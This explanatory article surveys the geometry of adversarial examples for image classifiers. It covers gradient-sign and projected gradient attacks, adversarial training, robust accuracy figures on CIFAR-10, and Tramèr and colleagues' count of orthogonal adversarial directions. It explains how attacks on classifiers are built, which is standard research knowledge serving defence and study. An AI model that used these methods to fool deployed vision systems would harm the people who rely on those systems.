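# Adversarial subspaces: the geometry of adversarial examples and how adversarial training changes it

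## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that a machine-learning model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. People usually construct these examples deliberately, by searching for the small change that most increases the model's error, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known about adversarial examples in neural networks for more than a decade, but nobody has yet found a training method that eliminates them.

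An adversarial subspace describes the same weakness geometrically. Around a typical test image, many mutually perpendicular directions of change lead to a wrong answer after a short distance. The adversarial subspace consists of every change that can be made by combining those directions. It takes geometry in thousands of dimensions to describe how many such directions there are, how far away the wrong answers lie, and how both change when a network trains on adversarial examples. Most of the vocabulary carries over from ordinary three-dimensional geometry.

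### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and therefore 784 numbers, each a brightness between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet photographs are larger, and at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels each has 150,528 numbers. Input space has one axis for each number in the image. Each image is a point in this space, and changing the image moves the point.

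A classifier takes such a point, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. (Networks usually convert the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which can be read as probabilities. This doesn't change the order of the classes.) The classifier therefore divides input space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary separates them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their scores are equal. This includes inputs where a third class scores higher than both. The predicted class changes only where the tied scores are the two highest, so "decision boundary" below refers only to those inputs.

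Requiring two scores to be equal imposes a single equation, which normally removes one dimension. If input space had three dimensions, the boundary would be a surface, like a wall. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 dimensions, so the boundary has 3,071, but a wall is still a fair picture of it because the boundary has a near side and a far side, lies at some distance from a given input, and may be flat or bent.

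### How large a change is

Measuring the distance to a decision boundary requires a measure of length, and the literature uses two. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. The points within an ℓ2 budget of an image form a ball around it, and the points within an ℓ∞ budget form a cube.

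The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 values by eight levels gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Switching one colour value from fully off to fully on gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but its ℓ∞ norm is also 1, about thirty times the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that two points picked at random in the CIFAR-10 input space have an expected squared distance of 512, or a distance of about 22.6. Even the corners of the attacker's cube, at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, are close to the original image by comparison.

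Given a norm and a budget ε, an adversarial example is an image x + δ whose highest-scoring class is wrong, where x is an image with a known correct class and δ is a change with norm at most ε. Papers don't all measure ε from the same baseline, so their budgets are not always directly comparable. For example, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) states ε as a fraction of the image's own norm, so its budget of 0.02 means 2% of that norm.

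### Directions and what they span

A direction in input space specifies how much each pixel of an image changes relative to the others. For example, moving along a direction might raise one pixel a little, lower another twice as much, and leave a third unchanged. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if the products of their corresponding coordinates add up to zero.

In a large hall, the directions east, north and up are mutually orthogonal. Someone who moves only east, north or in the opposite directions can reach any point on the floor, but never the ceiling. The floor is the span of east and north, and its dimension is two. Adding north-east doesn't extend the span, because north-east is already a combination of the other two. Adding the upward direction extends the span to the whole hall and its dimension to three, and no further direction is orthogonal to all three. The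 input space of CIFAR-10 has room for 3,072 mutually orthogonal directions. A set of 50 orthogonal directions from an image spans a 50-dimensional "floor" through that image, which still has far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

Finding several orthogonal directions that each lead to a wrong answer within the budget does not establish that every direction in their span does so, and the directions in between have to be measured too. In the hall, for example, suppose a wall stands two metres away to the east and three metres away to the north. If the wall runs straight between those two points, it is about 1.7 metres away to the north-east, closer than in either of the directions already measured. If it bulges outwards between them, it could be ten metres away to the north-east.

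Paiton and colleagues draw the plane spanned by two directions from a test image and colour each point by the predicted class. Each point in the drawing represents one input, and distances on the page match distances in input space. A projection of the entire space onto a page has neither property, because it places many different images on the same spot.

### The gradient, and how an attack uses it

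An attacker needs a better method than trial and error to find a harmful direction among thousands of dimensions. Attackers usually use the loss, the number that training reduces. For classifiers, this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero.

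Training a network involves calculating how the loss changes with small changes to the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour. An attacker holds the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with small changes to the image. This gives the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. A small change δ to the image changes the loss by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding entry of δ.

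The attacker's best small step depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, it follows the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value can change by up to a fixed amount, regardless of how much the others change. The best step therefore changes every value by the full amount, up where the gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. The small effects of these changes add up over many coordinates. If the 3,072 gradient entries had an average size of 0.01, a step of 8/255 would raise the loss by about 0.96 on this estimate, cutting the probability of the correct class to well under half of what it was.

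That estimate treats the loss as linear, which holds only close to the image. A projected gradient attack deals with this by taking several short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trains on CIFAR-10 with a version that starts at a random point inside the cube of half-width 8/255 around the image. At each step, the attack computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by 2/255 according to the sign of its gradient entry. The projection then moves any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. An attack must also move any value below 0 or above 1 back into that range, since no image contains such a value. The attack stops after ten steps, which are enough to cross the cube from one face to the opposite one, so it can in principle reach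 any part of the cube.

This procedure looks for a point of high loss within a fixed budget rather than the nearest point of the decision boundary, so measuring boundary distance requires a different search. A gradient search can also miss adversarial examples, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Natural training picks the weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training picks the weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done their worst to each image. The standard statement of the idea comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which places it in a tradition of robust optimisation going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. With θ for the weights, y for the correct class and L for the loss, the problem is:

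minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum, over all δ of norm at most ε, of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so a projected gradient attack approximates it. Each training step perturbs a batch of images to raise the loss under the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The aim is to leave no misclassified region within the perturbation budget around any training image. Achieving this does not guarantee the same around images outside the training set.

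The inner search accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Johnson and Rim's rule of thumb is that an attack of K steps multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly K, because every step needs its own gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in their own ten-step recipe in units of one forward pass, which is a single evaluation of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one to evaluate the network and two to compute the gradient for the weights. The ten attack steps take 20 units, since each needs one evaluation and one gradient for the image alone. Evaluating the unmodified image takes one more unit, and the weight update, which in their recipe compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, takes six. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

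Some variants of adversarial training reduce the computation by reusing gradients from one update to the next or by cutting the attack to a single step. Others drop the attack and penalise the network for having a steep or sharply curved loss around the training images, assuming that this local geometry is what matters for robustness.

### Robust accuracy and its present level

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within the budget. Strictly, an image should count towards robust accuracy only if no change within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Researchers cannot check every point of a 3,072-dimensional cube, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues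 point out that this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors.

The public leaderboard RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score when someone finds a more effective attack. One defence from 2020 dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% in this way. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain that the leaderboard excludes defences that act at random or run an optimisation for each input, because attacks tailored to these defences often break them. Almost all the defences near the top of the leaderboard use adversarial training.

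The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 75%, or just under 74% counting only RobustBench entries. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it as first in June 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. The leaderboard does not list their network, so other researchers have attacked it less. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) gives the record as 75.28%, for a modified version of the Bartoldson network, but a stronger attack has since reduced that figure to 73.10%.

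A naturally trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network from the 2017 paper that set out the min-max form has 44.04% robust accuracy. Much of the progress since then has come from scale, and the current leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Single-step training remains well behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for its single-step method on a much smaller network, and the only better result in its comparison comes from a multi-step method that uses several times as much computation. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks for this budget were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than naturally trained networks of the same or similar design.

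Not all of the remaining quarter should count as failure, because a budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these small images show. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with present methods, however much computing power is used. They then showed people the images that had fooled their best network. In that small study, human accuracy was also around 90%, because some of the perturbed images no longer looked like members of their original class.

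## Adversarial examples as directions of vulnerability

The idea of an adversarial subspace grew out of a disagreement about where adversarial examples lie. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. Jetley, Lord and Torr noted in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) that they found an imperceptible change for every image and every network they tried. It was puzzling that the same networks rarely misclassified ordinary test images when a misclassified image lay so close to each one.

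### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to practically every image, much like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Every interval of the number line contains rational numbers, but a number drawn at random from it has probability zero of being rational. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a toy classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number wrongly, so it has perfect accuracy on randomly drawn numbers even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each of them.

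Tanay and Griffin objected that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce so strange a rule. Szegedy and colleagues had only pointed to the high nonlinearity of deep networks. The analogy also can't be literally true of a neural network. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if a wrong class scores strictly higher at one point, it also scores higher everywhere in some small ball around that point. Every pocket therefore has some width, and the hypothesis must be that the pockets are very narrow.

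### Nearly linear networks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) was the main reply to Szegedy's suggestion of a year earlier. It argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that the direction of a change matters, rather than the exact point it reaches.

Their argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, each weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each coordinate by 0.01. If the attacker raises the coordinates with positive weights and lowers the others, each one adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, for a total shift of 1. If the attacker chooses at random whether to raise or lower each coordinate, most of the contributions cancel, typically leaving a shift of about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. Both changes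 have the same size, 0.01 in ℓ∞ and about 0.32 in ℓ2, but the first typically moves the score about thirty times as far as the second.

With n coordinates, weights of size m and a change of ε per coordinate, a change that matches the signs of the weights shifts the score by εmn, while a random one shifts it by roughly εm√n. The matched change therefore has about √n times the effect, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 390 times for an ImageNet photograph. This explains the original puzzle without assuming that adversarial examples lie in pockets. Ordinary variation between images rarely lines up with the weights, so it rarely shifts the score as much as an attacker's change of the same size can.

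The attacker doesn't need a perfect match either. If 750 of the 1,000 signs match and 250 do not, the score still shifts by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a change only has to lean towards the gradient of the loss and be large enough, and that adversarial examples therefore occupy "broad subspaces". (The word is loose here. In a linear model, the changes that raise the loss fill half of input space, because reversing any of them lowers it.)

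Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks from components that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If the loss is close to linear over the whole budget, a single step computed at the original image should be enough to fool the network. They called the best such step under an ℓ∞ budget the fast gradient sign method. They tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%. This ε is a quarter of the brightness range, which is a large change, although people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, altering each colour value by about one brightness level changed a network's answer on the photograph they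 show.

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how the ten class scores for one digit changed as they moved it along its gradient-sign direction. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Their results with random noise were consistent with the worked example. A maxout network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had an error of 86.2% under the attack, whereas training on the attack's examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

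Transfer between networks is also evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. An image made to fool one network often fools another, and there is no obvious reason for such pockets to coincide in two separately trained networks. Similar weights would explain the transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples made for a maxout network and looked at the cases where a second model was also wrong. A shallow linear classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is highly nonlinear and responds only near particular points, matched it 54.3% of the time. They acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

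### Slices through input space

Following one direction reveals little about what lies to either side of it. In a 2016 chapter of the book *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow coloured a plane through a test image by predicted class, as Paiton and colleagues later did. Researchers call such pictures church window plots because they look like stained glass. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), which adapted the method to images of galaxies, describes the horizontal axis as an adversarial direction and the vertical axis as a direction orthogonal to it.

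The two accounts predict different windows. Fine pockets would appear as scattered specks, or not at all if they were finer than the grid of points tested. A nearly linear network should produce a fairly straight boundary across the adversarial axis, with a wrong class filling the far side. If both axes are random directions, the area near the image should show almost only the correct class.

In a 2016 Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow showed the adversarial slices followed by slices along random directions, and concluded that "Adversarial examples are not noise". *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) found a similar contrast when it plotted a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy along one random direction and three directions from different attacks. The boundary was close to the image in the attack directions, with large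 misclassified regions beyond it, and much farther away in the random direction.

Church window plots show the shape of a region better than its size. *DeepAdversaries* warns that each plot's scale depends on its image, so distances are hard to compare between plots. Each two-dimensional plot also leaves out the other 3,070 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 input, so a region that looks broad in the plot could be very thin in other directions.

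### Noise added to adversarial images

Random noise moves an image in all dimensions, so it can test whether adversarial regions are thin. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added noise to images that were already adversarial. A little noise would push these images out of the adversarial region if they sat in tiny pockets. If they instead sat behind a flat boundary in n dimensions, noise as large as the original distortion would move them mostly parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√n of its length pointing towards or away from it.

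Tabacof and Valle tested a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the convolutional network OverFeat on ImageNet. For each model, they made 125 adversarial images by searching for the smallest distortion that produced a chosen wrong label. They then added Gaussian noise with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the distortion, drew 100 noisy copies at each level, and recorded whether the label stayed the same. They did the same with the original images.

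Moving all the adversarial images out of the regions where they were misclassified took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had created them, especially on ImageNet. The adversarial images were therefore not isolated points, though the original images withstood even stronger noise. The flat-boundary calculation gives a reason for the difference between datasets. OverFeat's ImageNet inputs have 146,523 coordinates, compared with 784 for MNIST, so a much smaller share of the noise points toward the boundary.

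Individual images varied widely around these averages. When the noise matched the distortion in size, almost every ImageNet image either kept its label in all 100 copies or lost it in all of them, so some adversarial images lay in regions where the label was stable and others did not. Noise copied from the distortion's own pixels had the same spread as the distortion but more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and it changed the ImageNet images' labels more often.

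Tabacof and Valle doubted the linear account for a different reason. If linearity causes the weakness, a linear classifier should be the easiest to fool, yet theirs seemed no more susceptible than the convolutional network on the same digits. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a shallow classifier more vulnerable, with 99.9% error against 89.4% for the maxout network. But their single-step attack relies on the model being linear, so it is strongest against the shallow classifier and may miss errors in the deep one. Tabacof and Valle searched for the smallest distortion that fools each model, which is a fairer comparison. Their result suggests that near-linearity is enough to make a network vulnerable but does not determine how vulnerable it is.

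### Boundary distances around adversarial examples

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured how far an image can move in each of many directions before its predicted class changes, and recorded the new class. They used 1,000 random orthogonal directions for each CIFAR-10 image. For each MNIST image they used 784, the maximum for a 784-pixel image, and searched both forwards and backwards along each direction.

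They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. They compared unmodified images with adversarial ones from several attacks, including a standard attack that stops as soon as the image is barely misclassified. Their own attack, OptMargin, requires the image to stay misclassified when moved a set distance in each of 19 random orthogonal directions.

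The barely misclassified images were very close to the boundary with the correct class in most directions. This makes them easy to correct with region classification, which classifies 100 random points in a small cube around the input and takes a majority vote. This defence recovered the right class for 95% of these images on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10.

Both accounts have difficulty explaining those percentages. If the boundary were flat, noise equally likely to go in either direction would return a misclassified image to its original class less than half the time, so the majority vote should fail. (Clipping out-of-range pixel values makes the noise less symmetric, though the effect is smaller for photographs than for digits that are mostly pure black and white.) The boundary must curve around many of these examples, leaving them at the tip of a misclassified region that is narrower than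 a flat boundary would allow.

The adversarial region widens quickly with distance from the original image. OptMargin's CIFAR-10 images had an average distortion of 1.13, compared with 0.82 for the barely misclassified ones, and region classification recovered the correct class for only 5% of OptMargin's images. The random points in the vote differed from the image by about 2.9 on the same measure, more than twice the distortion that had made it adversarial, so the vote would have recovered far more of the images if they had been in tiny pockets.

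Adversarial images still had different surroundings from unmodified ones. The decision boundary was generally closer to them, and most directions from an adversarial image led to the same neighbouring class. On MNIST, a small network trained on these distances and neighbouring classes distinguished OptMargin images from unmodified ones with 90.4% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 measurements are coarse because He and colleagues checked for a change of class only every 2 units, which is more than the distortion of a typical OptMargin image.

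Random noise can also cause errors on unmodified images if it is large enough. In the worked example, a random change must be about thirty times larger than a matched one to shift the score as far, but at that size it would succeed fairly often. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) estimated how often adding Gaussian noise to each CIFAR test image causes an error. Even for networks trained on noisy images, most test images had many errors among their noisy versions.

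The tests rule out tiny pockets as a general description, but they do not settle why the larger regions exist. In 2021, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* still listed "too nonlinear" and "too linear" among the explanations, and objected that none was both simple and experimentally testable. That objection seems too strong for the linear account, whose predictions about single-step attacks, noise and transfer were mostly right.

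### The directions that separate classes

Jetley and colleagues studied what else a network uses its vulnerable directions for. They located points on the boundary between each class and the rest, averaged the boundary's curvature at those points, and ranked directions in input space by how strongly the boundary curves along them. Moving an image along a strongly curved direction pushed it into or out of the class, largely regardless of the starting image. For instance, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made one CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog. Movement along flat directions barely changed any class score.

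They then kept only the components of the test images along a chosen set of directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of strongly bent directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved little. When they decomposed the perturbations from three attacks in the same way, most of the perturbation lay along the directions that preserved accuracy.

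The test also works in reverse. Jetley and colleagues collected perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the nearest decision boundary as flat and steps just across it, and extracted their most common directions. Classification accuracy also held up when images were reduced to these directions. When they confined DeepFool to directions that contributed little to classification, it needed much larger perturbations to succeed.

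In any classifier, there has to be some link between the directions the network uses and the directions along which it can be attacked, because a direction that never changes a score is useless for both. It is less obvious that the same small set of directions should matter most for both classification and attacks. If adversarial examples were defects separate from what the network had learned, it should be possible to remove the vulnerable directions and keep the accuracy.

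Jetley and colleagues tested a defence of that sort by shrinking ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again, which discards fine detail. Shrinking from 227 to 200 pixels a side lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, from 57.75% to 55.80%, and the share of DeepFool perturbations that worked fell from 100% to 32.75%. But making the perturbations five times larger raised their success rate to 94.35%, and making them ten times larger raised it to 97.65%. Measured as vectors, the largest of these were still only about 2% as long as the images. Shrinking to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by nearly ten points, and the tenfold perturbations still worked 88.30% of the time.

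These results apply to naturally trained networks and to defences that discard directions without retraining the network. Retraining can change how a network responds along a direction. Jetley and colleagues thought any real remedy would need to use features in a more sophisticated way.

### What a single direction leaves open

Vulnerability follows directions, but the work described so far does not show how many such directions there are around a given image. A gradient step gives one, and a church window plot adds a second that is usually not chosen to be harmful. The study by He and colleagues covered up to 1,000 directions, but these were random, and in random directions the boundary is usually far from an unmodified image. The directions that Jetley and colleagues found are averages over many images, so they help explain why one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, but they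 do not give the number of directions for any single image.

Paiton and colleagues write that testing one or two dimensions at a time could not show how many orthogonal directions from an image lead to a nearby boundary, or how the boundary behaves between those directions.

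## Counting orthogonal directions aligned with the gradient

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, were the first to directly measure how many orthogonal directions from a single image lead to a wrong answer. They wanted to explain transfer, and reasoned that two networks are likely to share some harmful directions if each has a great many. Their method arranges the directions evenly around the loss gradient, and its geometry also predicts how the count should change with the perturbation budget.

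### What the count means

The perturbations that make a network misclassify an image do not form a subspace in the mathematical sense. A subspace contains the zero vector and every multiple of each of its vectors, including negative ones. The zero perturbation leaves the image unchanged and correctly classified. Reversing a harmful perturbation usually lowers the loss, and shrinking it far enough brings the image back across the decision boundary. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up by much the same group, and suggest the word "cone", with a dimension that varies with the perturbation budget. That word is also slightly inaccurate, since a true cone would contain the shrunken perturbations too.

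Researchers can count the orthogonal directions that cause misclassification. For an image x and a budget ε, the count is the largest number k of mutually orthogonal perturbations, each of length at most ε, such that adding any one of them to x makes the network misclassify it. The adversarial subspace is the k-dimensional span of those perturbations. It also contains many harmless perturbations, including the reverse of nearly every harmful one.

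The count depends on the perturbation budget ε. Raising ε can add directions but never removes any, so a reported dimension means little without its ε. The count also depends on the search, because finding k directions shows only that at least k exist.

### How many directions can lean towards the gradient

The gradient is the best single direction for a small step, but it is a poor starting point for building a large set of orthogonal directions. If the loss is linear, a step orthogonal to the gradient doesn't change the loss, so no other direction in the set can increase it. Tramèr and colleagues had this problem with one of their earlier attempts, which found the best perturbation under a second-order approximation of the loss and then looked for the best one orthogonal to it. On MNIST it found an average of 1.00 successful directions per image, because the first perturbation was almost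 exactly the gradient and the next one failed.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, to be adversarial, a perturbation only has to be partly aligned with the gradient and large enough. A short lemma gives the number of orthogonal directions that can have a given alignment with the gradient. The more directions there are, the less closely each can align with it.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Let g be any vector, such as the gradient, and let u₁, …, u_k be mutually orthogonal directions of length 1. The lemma is that if each of these directions has a cosine of at least α with g, then k is at most 1/α².

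The proof is Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of a stick in a room equals the sum of its squared extents east, north and up. If one of those three extents is left out, the sum can only be smaller. In the same way, the extents of g along k orthogonal directions satisfy

(u₁·g)² + (u₂·g)² + … + (u_k·g)² ≤ ‖g‖²

where u·g is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates. Each extent is at least α‖g‖, so the left side is at least kα²‖g‖². Dividing by ‖g‖² gives kα² ≤ 1, and therefore k ≤ 1/α². Since k is a whole number, 1/α² rounds down, and k can never exceed the number of dimensions of the space.

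A cube shows that the limit is attainable. Three edges meet at each corner of a cube, and each makes an angle of about 55°, whose cosine is 1/√3, with the diagonal to the opposite corner. In k dimensions, k edges meet at each corner, and each has a cosine of 1/√k with the diagonal. If the cube is rotated so that its diagonal points along g, these edges give k orthogonal directions that are equally aligned with the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues use these directions, which span the gradient-aligned subspace. Many other choices work, because rotating the cube around its diagonal doesn't change the cosines.

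### From the gradient to a count

Now let g be the gradient of the loss at the image, and let γ be the rise in loss that it takes to change the predicted class. If the loss is linear, a perturbation of length ε whose direction has cosine c with the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖c. It succeeds if c is at least γ/(ε‖g‖). Using that value for α in the lemma gives

k = (ε‖g‖/γ)², rounded down

as long as this is no more than the number of dimensions. A doubled budget therefore gives about four times as many directions, and so does a loss that is twice as steep. If the network needs twice the rise in loss to change its answer, the count falls to about a quarter.

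The published paper inverts the value of α, giving it as ε‖g‖/γ. This can't be right, because α is a cosine and ε‖g‖/γ exceeds 1 whenever a gradient step is longer than it needs to be to succeed. The paper's verbal summary also reverses the relation, with the number of directions growing with γ and shrinking with ε. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* correctly states that k orthogonal perturbations of length ε can each raise the linearised loss by ε‖g‖/√k, and that no set of k can do better in every direction. Setting that rise equal to γ gives the formula above.

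The slip probably didn't affect the experiments. Nobody knows γ in advance for a real network, so the method tries several values and keeps the one that produces the most misclassified images. In effect, it tries cubes with different numbers of edges and tests each edge on the network.

### The count for a flat boundary

The same argument works with distances in place of losses. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and its nearest point is at distance r. A direction that has cosine c with the shortest path reaches the boundary after a distance of r/c, which is within the budget if c is at least r/ε. The lemma then gives

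k = (ε/r)², rounded down.

With a perturbation budget of ε = 5 and a boundary at distance r = 1, there are 25 orthogonal adversarial directions. Each is about 78° from the shortest path to the boundary and reaches the boundary at distance ε. When r is 2, the formula ε²/r² gives 6.25, so there are 6 directions, and when r equals ε there is only one.

The size of the image doesn't appear in the formula. A flat boundary at distance 1 gives 25 directions for both an MNIST image, with 784 dimensions, and an ImageNet photograph, with 150,528.

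For a flat boundary, then, the count is the boundary distance in another form. Only one direction, the shortest path to the boundary, comes from the network, and the other 24 dimensions come from the choice of cube. A high count for a real network is still informative, because it means the boundary stays close enough to reach in many directions nearly perpendicular to the gradient, where the linear approximation could easily have failed. But it doesn't show that the network has 25 separate weaknesses.

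### Counting under an ℓ∞ budget

Tramèr and colleagues left open how to build such a set under an ℓ∞ budget, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives a construction. The best single ℓ∞ step follows the signs of the gradient entries, so the new directions have to partly align with those signs.

One can build four orthogonal directions by randomly dividing the pixel values into four equal groups. Each direction follows the gradient's signs in three groups and reverses them in the fourth, with a different group reversed for each direction. Any two directions then agree on two groups and disagree on the other two, so their dot product is zero. Each direction matches 75% of the gradient's signs. On average, the matching entries contribute three quarters of the full step's effect and the mismatched entries subtract one quarter, which leaves half, or 1/√4.

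Suitable patterns, called regular Hadamard matrices, also exist for 16, 36, 64 and 100 directions. In the set of 100, each direction matches only 55% of the gradient's signs and keeps a tenth of the effect. As with lengths, each of k directions keeps 1/√k of the effect, and k orthogonal directions cannot all keep more.

The follow-up used these patterns on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, with 500 photographs that the network had classified correctly. It allowed budgets of up to 16 brightness levels per colour value and set a limit of 100 directions. The search found more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for 30% of the photographs, so large counts are not limited to small networks or handwritten digits.

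### Measured counts

The best-known figures come from two fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues built perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 5 for one network, the source, and then tried them on a deeper one, the target. They found an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial directions per digit on the source, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. On average, 24.87 of the 44.28 directions also fooled the target.

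An ℓ2 budget of 5 is large for these images. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it changes each by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Tramèr and colleagues moved digits straight towards the nearest test digit of another class, a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) changed its answer after an average distance of about 4. But the digits they show after a change of length 4 in a different direction are still easy to read, apart from a faint trace of another digit.

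The flat-boundary formula gives a rough check on the counts. A boundary distance of 0.75 would give 44 directions, and 0.35 would give 200. In a separate measurement on fully connected MNIST networks, the average distance along the gradient was 1.64, which gives only 9 directions. Averaging may explain part of the gap, since the count depends on the square of the distance and a few very vulnerable digits can raise the mean count substantially. The networks also differed in depth, and a digit has boundaries with nine other classes. The formula is more reliable for estimating how the count changes with the budget than for estimating its exact size.

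Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had far fewer of these directions. The source network had 15.18 on average, and only 2.24 of them transferred to a second convolutional network.

| MNIST networks, ℓ2 budget of 5 | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adversarial directions on the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
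| Random points in the span that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the span that fool the target | 89% | 63% |
| Transfer rate of the gradient attack alone | 94% | 69% |

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether inputs between the counted directions are adversarial. They drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span of those directions, and 99% of them fooled the fully connected source model and 89% fooled the target. They call the span a "dense subspace of adversarial inputs".

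The 99% figure can't hold for the whole span if the boundary is roughly flat. Reversing a perturbation that crosses a flat boundary leads away from it, so at most half of the points could be adversarial. The paper does not explain how the points were drawn, but the directions may have been combined using only positive weights. Such a combination, scaled to length ε, aligns with the gradient at least as closely as the separate directions do, so every one would cross a flat boundary. In that case, the 99% means that the wedge of input space between the counted directions is almost entirely misclassified. This is still strong evidence against isolated pockets, but the wedge is only a small part of a 44-dimensional subspace.

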